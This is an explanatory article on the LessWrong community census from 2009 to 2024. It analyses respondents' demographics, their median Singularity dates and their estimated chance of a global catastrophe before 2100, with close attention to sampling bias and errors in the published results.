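# The 2022 LessWrong Community Census and what it found on AI timelines and catastrophic risk

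## The census from 2009 to its revival in 2023

The 2022 LessWrong census was a volunteer survey of readers of LessWrong, an internet forum for discussing rationality and, increasingly, the risks of artificial intelligence. A user who posts as Screwtape wrote the questionnaire, ran it in January and February 2023 and published the results that March. The survey received 186 responses. Its questions ranged from age and diet to the odds that we live in a computer simulation.

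The published census results include no date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and no figure for p(doom), though people often turn to the census for the community's views on both. AGI means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do, and p(doom) is a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Two questions covered similar ground. One asked by what year the Singularity would occur, a point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that the future becomes hard to predict. The other asked how likely humanity is to reach 2100 without a global catastrophe, meaning an event that kills more than 90% of people, whether caused by AI, a pandemic, nuclear war or anything else. The chance of catastrophe is therefore 100% minus the answer. The results list this question under "P(Global Catastrophic Risk)", which wrongly suggests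 that the answers are probabilities of catastrophe, as one respondent pointed out while the survey was still open.

The median and quartiles are the best figures to use for both questions. Half the respondents gave an answer below the median, a quarter gave one below the first quartile, and three quarters gave one below the third. A few extreme answers barely change these figures but can greatly distort the mean. In the first survey, in 2009, one person expected the Singularity in the year 100,000, which raised the mean to 9,899, while the median was 2067. However, using medians doesn't correct for self-selection, since the respondents chose to take part and may differ from the readers who didn't.

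### Alexander's surveys, 2009 to 2014

LessWrong opened in February 2009 as an offshoot of the blog Overcoming Bias, where Eliezer Yudkowsky had been publishing the Sequences, the essays on rationality that became the forum's founding texts. Scott Alexander, then writing on the site as Yvain, asked for survey volunteers that April, and by 12 May he had posted *Survey Results* (2009), with 166 respondents. The survey already included the questions about the Singularity and about reaching 2100. Alexander warned readers that he was not a statistician.

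He skipped 2010 and returned in November 2011 with what he called the second census, which drew 1,090 people in 33 days. In *2011 Survey Results* he cautioned against treating that number as the size of the forum. Because 165 respondents reported zero karma (points from other users' votes) and 406 skipped the karma question, he could confirm only 519 as people who posted on the site.

LessWrong's *Surveys*, the site's index of survey posts, makes it possible to say who launched each later survey and when.

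| Survey | Organiser | When it ran | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Scott Alexander | Spring 2009 | 166 |
| 2011 | Scott Alexander | 33 days from 1 November | 1,090 |
| 2012 | Scott Alexander | 23 days from 3 November | 1,195 |
| 2013 | Scott Alexander | 40 days from 22 November | 1,636 |
| 2014 | Scott Alexander | 27 days from 26 October | 1,503 |
| 2016 | namespace, with Elo | 24 March to 1 May | 3,083 (over 1,600 complete) |
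| 2017 | namespace | From 13 September | About 300 complete |
| 2020 | B Jacobs | June and July | 61 |
| 2022 | Screwtape | 30 January to 27 February 2023 | 186 |

In *2014 Survey Results*, Alexander saw no good evidence that the 2014 dip in responses reflected a decline. The survey had closed thirteen days earlier than the previous one, and about ten responses a day were still coming in, so the extra time would have brought the total to about the same level.

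In *2012 Survey Results* he had already described friends who were deeply involved in the community but had not heard of the survey until he mentioned it in person. One spent her time in the forum's chat channel, and another mostly went to meetups. He also estimated that of his roughly 1,200 respondents, 500 had taken the previous survey, 400 had been around for it but had not taken it, and 300 were new. So even at its height, the census missed many of the people it set out to count, and the people it missed changed from year to year.

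### Where the respondents went

By 2014, Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, was drawing much of the same readership as LessWrong, and that year he gave it a separate survey. The *SSC Survey* (2014) still closely resembled the LessWrong survey, and anyone who had taken the LessWrong survey and marked that they read the blog could skip it. Alexander then stopped running the LessWrong survey, and nobody held one in 2015.

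The user namespace took over the survey in 2016 and tried to reach people who had left LessWrong. It was now called the "LessWrong Diaspora Survey", and Alexander, the blogger Ozy Frantz and others linked to it from their own sites. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) reports 3,083 respondents, about twice the 2014 figure. Of these, 832 said they were active on Slate Star Codex, compared with 353 on LessWrong. Among those who answered a question about commenting, 84.6% had not commented on LessWrong that year.

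The 3,083 figure for 2016 includes people who started the form but didn't finish it. *HOWTO* (2017), namespace's post-mortem of the next survey, reports that just over 1,600 people finished. Alexander had used Google Forms, which keeps only submitted responses, so those 1,600 should probably be compared with his 1,636 in 2013. On that reading, participation in 2016 stayed about level, with help from other people's blogs, rather than doubling.

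The next survey, in 2017, failed. *2017 LessWrong Survey* (2017), the launch post, asked for reactions to a planned rebuilding of the site, and namespace dropped the word "Diaspora" from the title. Readers of Slate Star Codex who knew the Sequences well later told namespace that they had thought the survey was meant for somebody else. The survey ran on LimeSurvey, which namespace had chosen in 2016 partly to keep personal answers away from Google. It was slow and had many small faults, and the person who hosted it no longer had time to maintain it. Eventually most visitors saw an error message that wrongly said their responses could not be saved, and namespace gave up and closed the survey with about 300 complete responses. Alexander had not linked to it this time, and it never reached the main section of LessWrong. When namespace asked people why they had not taken it, the most common answer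 was its length, about 150 questions on a single page.

No one ran a census in 2018 or 2019. The next one, reported in *2020 LessWrong Demographics Survey Results* (Jacobs, 2020), had 61 respondents. The moderators had kept the survey off the front page by classing it as a "personal blog" post, which most visitors never see, and one commenter who read the site almost daily had missed it. A member of the site's team explained that discussion of the community itself is tempting, so the team deliberately steers the front page toward other subjects. The team had planned a fuller survey of its own for that spring, but the pandemic changed its priorities.

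Alexander's blog surveys, meanwhile, drew thousands of respondents. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017) is based on 5,500 responses, and its *SSC Survey Results 2020* (2020) on 8,043. *ACX Survey Results 2022*, from the successor blog Astral Codex Ten, is based on 7,341.

Screwtape attributes the low numbers mainly to the survey no longer being a yearly habit, and secondly to its later organisers being less well known than Alexander. Judging by karma, he estimated that he was about a fortieth as prominent. Differences in publicity explain the record at least as well. The 2016 survey followed a missed year and had an organiser with a far smaller following than Alexander's, but it matched his best turnout because popular blogs linked to it. The 2017 and 2020 surveys had no such help, and turnout fell. The 2022 census reached LessWrong's front page, but Screwtape deliberately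 did not advertise it elsewhere because he wanted responses from people who would see it on LessWrong, not from rationalists on Twitter or Tumblr. Its 186 responses are roughly what one would expect from that choice, so they are poor evidence that the forum's readership had shrunk.

### The revival

In October 2022 somebody asked on LessWrong what had happened to the annual surveys. On 7 November a user called SurfingOrca offered to restart them. *2022 LessWrong Census?* (2022) proposed a census with more emphasis on alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) and on "beliefs about AI and timelines". Commenters welcomed the idea, and one had already drafted about 200 questions. Others urged SurfingOrca to plan the census with the site's moderators and to use an old survey as the template, because changes in wording would spoil comparisons over time. One asked that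 any section on AGI be optional, saying that AI was swamping the site and not everyone cared about it.

SurfingOrca's census never appeared, as far as Screwtape could tell. Had it done so, LessWrong might well have a 2022 figure for AGI timelines.

On 25 January 2023, Screwtape posted his own draft, titled *2022 Less Wrong Census/Survey* (2023), asking for comments and giving a launch date five days away. He kept the label "2022", reasoning that answers from late January or early February could count toward the previous year. He leaned strongly toward keeping any question that had appeared in at least three earlier surveys. Ben Pace, one of the site's administrators, had sent him a long document of new ideas, which he read in full but used very little.

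Screwtape tried to keep questions the same so that answers could be compared across a series going back to 2009, and he applied this even to small points of format. A commenter suggested asking for a percent sign after each probability, to catch respondents who write 0.5 when they mean 50%. Screwtape refused because earlier surveys had told people to leave the sign off, and keeping that instruction would let anyone average old and new answers together. He did accept changes that he could convert back, such as asking for time in the community in years instead of months. The awkward wording of the catastrophe question was also kept under this policy. When a respondent queried it, Screwtape replied that he believed it had not changed since 2012.

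After two failures, Screwtape also wanted the census to look as familiar and reliable as it had under Alexander, and he later said he had left out questions he would otherwise have asked. He went back to Google Forms to avoid the troubles of 2017. The gap in the results exists because he inherited his questions about the future from surveys Alexander had designed between 2009 and 2014, which contained questions on the Singularity and on surviving to 2100.

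Most links to the old data were dead, which limited the data available for the policy. By January, Screwtape had recovered the raw answers for only 2014 and 2016, and he asked readers to search their own files for the other years.

The census opened on 30 January. The launch post gave two reasons for putting it on the front page: it comes only once a year, so an exception would not lead to many other surveys appearing there, and more responses make better statistics. It was on the front page by early the next day. Of the 186 responses, 172 came in the first week, ten in the second and two in each of the last two weeks. The form closed at the end of February, and the results appeared on 8 March.

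### The dispute over its status

Screwtape had called it the "General Census", and within a day or so several commenters questioned Screwtape's right to do so. The sharpest of them argued that a census takes hundreds of hours of clever people's time, and that a user with less than 1,000 karma should not decide alone to use that time. This commenter wanted Screwtape to close the form and hold a discussion first. The request for comments had been open for only five days and had a single-digit score, whereas readers had upvoted SurfingOrca's offer. The commenter wrote that going ahead regardless was a bad sign about how far to trust Screwtape with sensitive private data. Another user objected more mildly that the title suggested a LessWrong team project, and that people might give the team information they would not give a stranger.

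A third objection was that a failed census wastes participants' time and makes them slower to join the next one, since filling in a census is worthwhile only if many others do too. This was a reasonable worry so soon after 2017 and 2020, and it applied to any organiser, whatever their karma.

Screwtape replied that he knew of no rule about karma, and that B Jacobs, who had run the 2020 survey, also had less than 1,000. He said Pace had known of the plan and had not objected. He would withdraw the census if anyone on the site's team asked him to, if Jacobs wanted to run it, or if SurfingOrca had one ready within 48 hours. He pointed out that nobody held the post of census administrator and that without his census there would be none. He also offered to bet ten dollars, at five to one, that neither the 2009 nor the 2011 survey had been run by a site administrator or had official approval in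 advance.

That last point is partly fair, since Alexander had no official position either. But one critic replied that Alexander had the community's trust, which he had earned by writing. Screwtape had recently become the coordinator of meetups for readers of Alexander's blog, and one commenter thought this gave him some moral authority. The privacy concern applied regardless of precedent, and Screwtape's best answer to it was how he later handled the data. About a third of the respondents asked to stay out of the public dataset, and he left them out. Where three or fewer people came from one country, he changed the country to "Other" so that nobody could identify them by it.

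A team member apologised for not speaking up sooner and explained that the team had known about the plan, was realistically not going to run a survey itself, and thought the questions reasonable. The member wrote that the team did not support the census, "but neither do we wish to block it." The same member proposed adding "Unofficial" to the title, and suggested that a score of about 100 karma would give the census enough community legitimacy to count as official anyway. Screwtape added the word to the post and the form. The post has 97 karma in the site's index. The 2023 and 2024 censuses, which Screwtape also ran, still have "Unofficial" in their titles.

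## Who answered the 2022 census

The typical respondent was an atheist American man in his late twenties who worked with computers. The mean age was 30.1 and the median 28. Men made up 88.5% of respondents and white people 82.7%. The United States was the most common country of residence, at 51.1%, followed by the United Kingdom at 10.8%. By occupation, 36% were in practical computing and another 18% in AI. On religion, 70.5% chose "atheist and not spiritual". Libertarians (33.9%) outnumbered liberals (27.3%). In ethics, 61.7% leaned toward consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. The median respondent had spent five years in the community, and a fifth had spent more than ten.

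These percentages leave out people who skipped the question. For most questions that was only a handful of people, but just 115 of the 186 respondents gave an income and just 46 gave an IQ.

### Changes since the earlier surveys

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 27.2 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 30.1 |
| Median age | 25 | 25 | 26 | 25 | 26 | 28 |
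| Male | 96.4% | 89% | 89.2% | 88.8% | 87.2% | 88.5% |
| Atheist, not spiritual | 81.7% | 73.5% | 74.3% | 71.1% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| Libertarian | 45% | 32.3% | 30.3% | 26.7% | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| Liberal | 38.4% | 34.5% | 36% | 35.5% | 27.7% | 27.3% |
| Works in AI | – | 3.9% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Median income | – | – | $35,000 | $37,000 | $30,800 | $70,000 |

The mix of religious views and moral philosophies among respondents hardly changed between 2014 and 2022 (60% were consequentialists in 2014). The proportion of men in 2022 was also within the narrow range found in the 2011 to 2014 surveys.

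Respondents did get older. Their mean age stayed near 27 from 2009 to 2014 and was 28 in 2016, which is possible only if young newcomers keep replacing people who leave. It had passed 30 by 2022 and was 30.5 in the 2023 census. If the same people had answered in 2014 and 2022, the mean would have risen by about eight years. It rose by less than two and a half, so young people were still arriving, but too few to stop the mean from rising. Students fell from 36.8% of respondents in 2014 to 20.3% in 2022.

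The largest change from 2014 was in occupation. That year, 42 of 1,503 respondents (2.8%) worked in AI or studied it, compared with 32 of the 178 who gave a field in 2022 (18%). The 2022 sample was small, but the 2023 census had three times as many respondents and found a similar share, 15.6%. The people answering the forum's questions about the future therefore had far more professional exposure to AI than those Alexander had surveyed.

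The mean income was $119,235, up from $54,129 in 2014 and about $64,600 in 2016, and it stayed in six figures after the one extreme answer was removed. The drop in students, the higher average age and the number of people working in AI are the more likely explanations. US prices rose by roughly a quarter over the same period, which explains only a small part of the increase. Screwtape was puzzled by the rise, and his best guess was that high earners had pulled the mean up less in the earlier surveys because those surveys were larger. But a larger sample makes a mean steadier without making it lower, and the median had also more than doubled.

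The libertarians' lead in 2022 may be due to chance. Even if the 165 respondents had been a random sample, the libertarians' 34% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. Screwtape blamed the lead on his mistake of letting people who chose "Other" type in their own answer, because liberals came first in 2023 (32.3% to 25.2%) after he had moved the typed answers to a separate question. This is a less likely explanation, because the 2022 results count only ten answers under "Other". If all ten people had picked "Liberal", there would have been 55 liberals, still one fewer than the 56 libertarians. In Alexander's surveys, libertarians came first only in 2009. Some of the movement on the left comes from labels. When Alexander renamed the "Socialist" option "Social Democratic" in 2014, about eight points' worth of liberals moved to it.

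### How well the sample represents LessWrong's readers

In a comment on the launch post, Ben Pace estimated that an annual survey would be trying to reach about 10,000 people on the site. By that estimate, just under 2% of them answered the census.

The 2% who answered were unusually committed. Nearly all the answers came in the first week, from a post on LessWrong alone, so the census mostly reached people who visited the site in those few days, and frequent visitors were the most likely to do so. The median respondent spent 15 minutes a day there. Only 12.6% read the forum without having an account, down from 35.1% in 2014, while the share who had written a post roughly doubled, from about 21% to 40%. Meetup organisers also seemed surprisingly common, with 22 people saying they had organised at least one meetup and only 19 saying they attended regularly. Screwtape, who coordinates meetups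 himself, suspected that this was an artefact of who had taken the census.

More than 800 people who considered themselves members of the LessWrong community took Astral Codex Ten's long 2022 reader survey but did not answer the census. In the public data from that survey, 936 people identified as members, while only 88 census respondents said they had taken it. Some of those who did not answer the census may rarely have opened the forum.

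Data on who had read the Sequences suggest the same, though less clearly. In 2022, 39.7% of respondents had read all or nearly all of them, up from 28.4% in 2014. Screwtape attributed most of the rise to selection, because fewer people found the census after 2016 and those who did were especially keen on LessWrong. But the figure fell only to 38.2% in 2023, when he publicised the census more widely and the proportion of readers without accounts rose to 22.6%. Selection alone should have produced a larger drop, so part of the rise may be real. Respondents in 2022 had also had more time to do the reading than those in 2013, whose median time in the community was two years.

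It is tempting to think that more responses would have solved the problem. They would have reduced random error, but the bias comes from differences in how likely people are to respond. Suppose that a quarter of 10,000 readers have finished the Sequences, and that those readers are twice as likely as the rest to take a census. Then:

- with 186 respondents, about 74 will have finished the Sequences, or 40%;
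- with 1,860 respondents, about 744 will have finished them, which is still 40%.

A larger survey would shrink the margin of error from about seven points to about two, but the estimate would still be 15 points too high, and people would be more confident in a wrong number. To remove the 15-point error, an organiser would have to pick readers at random and persuade most of them to answer, get answers from nearly all readers, or know enough about the whole readership to reweight the sample.

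Agreement between surveys doesn't rule out bias, because surveys that recruit in the same way can share the same error. In 2011 Alexander noticed that most of the average probabilities were within a point or two of those from 2009, though the sample was more than six times as large. He took this as evidence that the survey was measuring prevailing rationalist opinion. One reader correctly objected that newcomers' views were not independent of those of established members, so an initial bias could easily persist.

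Neighbouring surveys face this too. *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* warned that it had used a convenience sample, looking for people in places where its organisers already knew how to find them, and that those who replied were unlikely to be representative. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time.)

Screwtape's experience in 2023 shows that where a survey is advertised can noticeably change who answers it. He asked different groups to announce that year's census on different days and counted the new responses. Brief announcements on two podcasts, *The Bayesian Conspiracy* and *The Mindkiller*, produced about as large a jump as a banner on LessWrong's front page. He couldn't distinguish the effect of any other announcement from noise. The podcasts went first, so some of the people they brought in might otherwise have answered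 later because of the banner.

### Overlap with neighbouring communities

Screwtape wanted to know how much LessWrong overlapped with effective altruism and with the readership of Alexander's blog. The census asked people to name the adjacent communities they belonged to, and only about 104 did. The published figures, 71.2% for effective altruism and 59.6% for the blog, are too high because they leave out everyone who skipped the question, and people who belonged to no adjacent community had little reason to answer it. Of all 186 respondents, 74 (39.8%) named effective altruism and 62 (33.3%) named the blog.

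Those lower figures may be slightly too low, because some people skip questions for other reasons. The blog figure in particular depends on what counts as membership, since 88 respondents had taken the blog's own survey, 26 more than said they belonged to its community. In 2023 Screwtape used a better measure, asking about each community separately and offering the answers "yes", "sorta" and "no". For effective altruism, 28.2% said yes and 34.7% said sorta. For the blog, 34.1% said yes and 33.9% said sorta. The 2023 results suggest that effective altruism had not grown much among LessWrong's respondents, since 28.1% had identified with it in 2014.

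Of the Astral Codex Ten readers who were asked in 2022 whether they identified as LessWrongers and answered, about 14% said yes, 42% said "sorta" and 44% said no. The evidence of overlap with effective altruism was only indirect. In that movement's 2020 survey, 8.2% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong. Screwtape had once polled an Astral Codex Ten meetup and found that everyone else there considered themselves members of all three communities. He concluded from the surveys that the overlap was smaller than he had thought, though he called his own comparison of different questions from different years irresponsible.

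### Joke answers and mistakes

A few people give absurd answers to surveys, either as a joke or because they misread the question. Rationalists call the share who do this the "lizardman constant", and Screwtape expected it to be around 5%. To find such people, he asked for the probability that shape-shifting reptilian people control the world. The mean answer was 0.3%, the median was zero and the highest was 7%. He had decided in advance to treat answers of 1% or more as suspicious, and he checked how those respondents answered the other questions. Few of them were firm sceptics about religion and the supernatural, but they otherwise answered much like everyone else, and he thought they weren't just trolls.

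That is mildly reassuring, since somebody out to spoil the data would probably have written 100, and nobody did. But the question would expose only the most careless jokers. In 2023 Screwtape asked instead whether Barack Obama was secretly a hippopotamus. Of the 513 people who answered, two were practically certain that he was and one gave an obvious joke figure. At that rate, the 2022 sample would have contained about one such person, so finding none was partly luck. The final question, whether people had answered honestly, doesn't help because all 179 who replied said yes.

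Misread instructions distorted the results more than joke answers did. The census asked for Canada's population in 1970 in millions, but several people wrote out the full number, which raised the mean to about 3.5 trillion. After Screwtape converted those answers, the mean was 32 million. The median changed much less, from 24 million to 20.5 million, close to the correct 21 million.

The published results also contain mistakes that have nothing to do with the respondents:

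- **Voting.** The figures appear twice, with the labels swapped. One table has 75.5% not voting and the other has 75.5% voting. The second is almost certainly correct, because about two thirds of those who answered in 2013 and 2014 were voters.
- **American parties.** Two tables agree on 36 Democrats, but one has two Republicans and the other seven.
- **Countries.** New Zealand's six respondents appear as 6.6% when they were 3.2%. The percentages for the smaller countries fit a calculation that divided by the 91 people outside the United States instead of by all 186.
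- **Moral views.** The table lists 48 believers in natural law, at 3.2%. The 2014 results have exactly the same line, and the other 2022 answers add up to 100% without it, so it is evidently a leftover from the older text.

Screwtape's sketch of the "median LessWronger" has similar problems. It describes a thirty-year-old with about six years in the community, but those figures are means. The medians are 28 and five years. It also describes this person as a Democrat, an effective altruist and a member of the blog's community, although fewer than half of the respondents said each of these applied to them.

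Readers can correct some of these slips from the printed counts, but they can't fully check the rest because the public dataset leaves out the third of respondents who asked not to be included. That share was much smaller in 2011, when 160 of 1,090 respondents opted out, and in the Astral Codex Ten survey, where about one in twenty did. Screwtape calculated the published figures before removing anyone, and he warned that other people's analyses might differ for that reason.

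## When respondents expected the Singularity

"By what year do you think the Singularity will occur?" is one of the oldest questions in the census. The question doesn't define the term, and respondents have not all meant the same thing by it. *Survey Results* reports that of the 114 people who had an opinion in 2009, 85 favoured Yudkowsky's version and 29 favoured Robin Hanson's. Yudkowsky expected an AI that rapidly improves itself. Hanson, the economist who founded Overcoming Bias, expected a sudden jump in economic growth, driven by software copies of human minds.

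The instructions changed once. In 2011 the survey asked for the year that the Singularity was as likely to fall before as after, and people who did not expect one could leave the box blank. Several respondents found this ambiguous. For example, someone might see a 60% chance that a Singularity ever happens and think that, if it does, any year from 2020 to 2120 is equally likely. They could answer 2070, the halfway year if it happens, or 2103, the year by which the total chance reaches 50%. In 2012 Alexander resolved the ambiguity by asking people to assume that a Singularity will happen and to leave the box blank only if they thought it too unlikely to be worth assuming. Since Screwtape kept old wording wherever he could, the 2022 dates are best read as making the same assumption.

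The published dates therefore leave out the strongest sceptics. In 2022, 161 people answered the question about global catastrophe but only 135 gave a Singularity year, so at least 26 people answered the first question but not the second. If all 26 meant "never", the median of the 161 answers would be the 81st-earliest date, which is about the 60th percentile of the dates given and falls between 2043 and 2060. Some of the 26 may have had no idea, so the true effect is probably smaller.

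### The dates from 2009 to 2024

The table covers the surveys that Alexander and Screwtape ran. It has no row for 2012 because Alexander didn't publish the answers to this question that year. A reader who went through the raw data had to throw out answers such as 30, 1800 and 2,147,483,647, the largest number that many computer programs can store.

| Census | Answers | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Years until the median date |
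|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | – | – | 2067 | – | 58 |
| 2011 | – | 2050 | 2080 | 2150 | 69 |
| 2013 | 1,195 | 2060 | 2090 | 2150 | 77 |
| 2014 | 1,177 | 2060 | 2090 | 2150 | 76 |
| 2022 | 135 | 2035 | 2042.5 | 2060 | 20 |
| 2023 | 397 | 2033 | 2040 | 2060 | 17 |
| 2024 | 201 | 2032 | 2040 | 2060 | 16 |

While Alexander ran the survey, the median date respondents gave for the Singularity kept getting later. It moved back 23 years in the five years between the 2009 and 2014 surveys. The change in the question's wording in 2012 can't explain this, because asking people to assume that a Singularity will happen should make their answers earlier.

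In 2011, some readers suspected that the question just before the Singularity one, about surviving to 2100, was biasing people toward a late date. Alexander swapped the order after 104 responses and compared the two sets of answers. In *2011 Survey Results* he reports no significant difference, and the difference he did find was in the opposite direction from the one readers suspected. But he used a t-test, which compares means, and in the same paragraph he called the mean for this question useless because some people had entered huge numbers. Unless he removed those answers first, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

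By 2022 the dates were far earlier. The median was 2042.5, and the third quartile was 2060, which had been the first quartile in 2014. In other words, about three quarters of respondents in 2022 gave a date of 2060 or earlier, compared with about a quarter in 2014.

### One answer and the mean

The mean for 2022 was the year 9476, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers spread) of 86,212 years. Screwtape then removed every answer that was in the past or had more than four digits. That took out three people, and the results changed as follows:

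| | All 135 answers | After removing three |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9476.3 | 2059.4 |
| Standard deviation | 86,212 | 53.2 |
| First quartile | 2035 | 2035 |
| Median | 2042.5 | 2043 |
| Third quartile | 2060 | 2060 |

Multiplying each published mean by its number of answers gives totals of 1,279,300 and 271,841, so the three missing answers add up to about 1,007,000. Nearly all of that must have come from one person. A single answer of 1,000,000 among ordinary ones would give a mean of about 9,450 and a standard deviation of about 85,900, very close to the published figures. Two answers of 500,000 would give the same mean but a standard deviation of only about 60,000.

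The same person's answer also spoiled one of Screwtape's other findings. Screwtape looked for links between attending meetups and everything else in the census, and found a correlation of −0.068 with the Singularity year. That might suggest that people who go to meetups expect a slightly earlier Singularity, but when one value is this extreme, the correlation depends almost entirely on who gave it. If attendance is scored 0, 1 or 2, one million-year answer from somebody who never goes to meetups would produce a correlation of about −0.06 by itself.

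Extreme answers distorted the mean in other years too. In 2013, people who filled the box with nines pushed it to 167 billion. Removing the impossible answers brought it down to 2150, while the median moved only from 2090 to 2089. In 2023 the worst answers were years in the past, so removing them raised the mean from 2050.8 to 2071.3. Screwtape then dropped everyone who had answered 2500 or later, which lowered the mean to 2058.6, but he warned that this cutoff was arbitrary. The median stayed at 2040 throughout. Alexander had remarked in *2014 Survey Results* that the mean depended almost entirely on which answers one chose to delete.

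### How precise the 2022 median is

Outliers have little effect on the median, but 135 answers is still a small sample. If those 135 people were a random draw from a much larger readership, each would have an even chance of giving a date earlier than the readership's true median. The number who did so would have a standard deviation of √(135 × ½ × ½), or about 5.8, and 95% of the time it would fall within about 11 of the expected 67.5. The 95% confidence interval for the true median would therefore run from about the 56th to the 79th answer in order of date, or roughly from the 42nd to the 58th percentile.

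The 42nd and 58th percentiles both lie between the first and third quartiles, so the true median should fall between 2035 and 2060, and probably well inside that range. The 2022 median is therefore clearly earlier than the 2014 median of 2090, but the range is too wide to distinguish 2042 from 2040, so the small differences between the last three censuses mean little. These comparisons don't account for self-selection among respondents.

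### Changed minds or changed respondents

The shift of nearly 50 years may have happened because people changed their minds as AI improved, or because the census reached different people.

Respondents had plenty of reasons to change their minds. When Alexander closed his last survey in 2014, no program had beaten a top professional at the board game Go, and no language model could hold a useful conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two months before the census opened, and GPT-4 about two weeks after it closed. Because the two surveys were eight years apart, comparing them can't show how much of the change came after ChatGPT's release.

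The respondents had also changed in ways that should have made the dates earlier. The 2022 census reached an unusually committed group, and far more of them worked in AI. In a comment on the 2011 results, one reader had combined karma, reading of the Sequences and time in the community into a measure of involvement for 822 respondents. The more involved people gave earlier dates and were more likely to give a date at all.

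The change from 2009 to 2011 gives a very rough idea of how much the makeup of the sample could matter. The 2011 sample was much larger and included many newcomers, and its median date was 13 years later. Even if the newcomers caused that whole difference, and the narrower 2022 sample completely reversed it, more than 30 years of the subsequent shift toward earlier dates would remain.

The AI workers can't account for the rest. In the most extreme case, all 32 of them gave a year and theirs were the 32 earliest answers in the census. Removing them would leave 103 answers, and the middle one would be the 84th earliest of the original 135. That answer is below the third quartile, so the median would be no later than 2060.

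A similar calculation applies to selection of any kind. About a quarter of the 2014 answers fell before 2060, compared with about three quarters in 2022. If nobody had changed their mind, people with dates before 2060 would have to have been about nine times as likely to take the 2022 census as people with later dates. This figure is approximate because many people choose round years such as 2060 itself. A general survey on the front page of LessWrong seems unlikely to put off people with later dates so strongly. Some of them may have left the forum over those eight years while people worried about AI arrived, but this turnover could explain the shift only if the replacement was almost complete.

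The 2023 census provides a partial test of whether the early dates in 2022 came from a small and unusually devoted group. It was larger and more widely advertised, and almost two thirds of its respondents said they had never taken the census before. If such a group had caused the early dates, the median should have moved back toward 2090, but it was 2040.

This makes a fluke very unlikely, but three quarters of the 2023 respondents still found the census through LessWrong, so a bias common to the forum's regular visitors could have affected both years. The later respondents had also seen GPT-4, which may have led them to predict earlier dates and hidden some of the effect of a broader sample. Even so, people changing their minds better explains most of the shift, and the change in respondents added perhaps a decade.

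The dates then barely changed. In 2024 the median was again 2040, from 201 answers, though this is weaker confirmation than it seems because just over half of that year's respondents had taken an earlier census. Only the first quartile kept getting earlier, from 2035 to 2033 and then 2032. Opinion may have shifted more than the medians suggest, because when many people pick the same round year, a good number of them can change their views without changing the median.

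### Why a Singularity date is not an AGI date

In 2023 Screwtape added a question closer to AGI, asking by what year AI would "be able to do intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do". The 425 answers had a median of 2030, ten years earlier than the Singularity median from the same census. The quartiles were 2026 and 2035, so about three quarters of the answers were no later than 2035. Only about a quarter of the Singularity dates were earlier than 2033.

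The two dates can differ without contradiction. Someone may expect AI to match human experts in 2030 but think progress will become too fast to predict only after years of further research, chip-making and construction. Others may have a stricter idea of the Singularity, or may have read the new question generously, since "intellectual tasks" could mean all such tasks, most of them or only some. Thirty-one people gave 2023 or an earlier year, and Screwtape conceded that those who thought it had already happened had a point about the wording. Excluding all 31 moved the first quartile to 2027 but left the median at 2030.

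So even this question gives only an approximate date for AGI. Nor does the ten-year gap between the medians mean that a typical respondent expected a ten-year wait. Imagine three people who give these answers:

| | Expert tasks | Singularity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2027 | 2060 | 33 years |
| Second person | 2030 | 2035 | 5 years |
| Third person | 2040 | 2040 | None |

The median dates for AGI and the Singularity are 2030 and 2040, ten years apart, but the median gap between a respondent's two dates is five years. Subtracting ten years from the 2022 median, which would give 2032 or 2033, is therefore not a reliable way to get an AGI date for that census. The 2022 respondents were also mostly different people, answered before GPT-4 came out, and were not asked when they expected AGI.

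### The dates beside the forecasts of late 2026

Screwtape has since run another census. In the launch post, *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), he planned to close the form on 8 January 2026 and publish an analysis later that month. The responses therefore predate nearly all of 2026's AI progress.

By the end of that year, some forecasters expected very capable AI much sooner than most census respondents had. The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario Alexander helped write, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. The update reported that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slowed development. It put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 between 35% and 65%. The same month, Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was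 seriously wrong"* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

The fairest comparison is with the 2023 question about expert tasks, since neither group was forecasting a Singularity. The AI Futures Project gave roughly even odds that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything at least two years before the 2023 respondents' median date for AI meeting the lower standard Screwtape set. Only about a quarter of those respondents had named 2026 or earlier. A few professional forecasters don't represent LessWrong's readers, some of whom have surely changed their own dates since. But the median of 2042.5 was collected before GPT-4 and is no guide to what those readers expected by late 2026.

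## How likely respondents thought a global catastrophe was

On average, respondents gave a 40.8% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than 90% of people before 2100. This is calculated from the 59.2 listed in the 2022 results as "P(Global Catastrophic Risk)", which, despite its label, is the average chance of reaching 2100 without such a catastrophe.

The published quartiles for the chance of survival were 30%, 70% and 88.25%. Subtracting them from 100% reverses their order, so for the chance of catastrophe the first quartile is 11.75%, the median is 30% and the third quartile is 70%.

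The 2023 census kept the old wording and the 2024 census reversed it, so the 2024 figures need no conversion.

| Census | Answers | Published mean | Mean chance of catastrophe | First quartile | Median | Third quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 161 | 59.2% | 40.8% | 11.75% | 30% | 70% |
| 2023 | 493 | 57.6% | 42.4% | 20% | 35% | 70% |
| 2024 | 236 | 38.7% | 38.7% | 10% | 30% | 65.25% |

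After conversion, the mean level of concern fell by less than four points between 2023 and 2024, which is small enough to be chance. The published means make the drop look much larger, from 58% to 39%.

The mean is more useful here than for the Singularity dates. Answers are limited to between 0 and 100, so one absurd answer among 161 can move the mean by only about 0.6 points. The mean is higher than the median because a sizeable minority gave very high figures.

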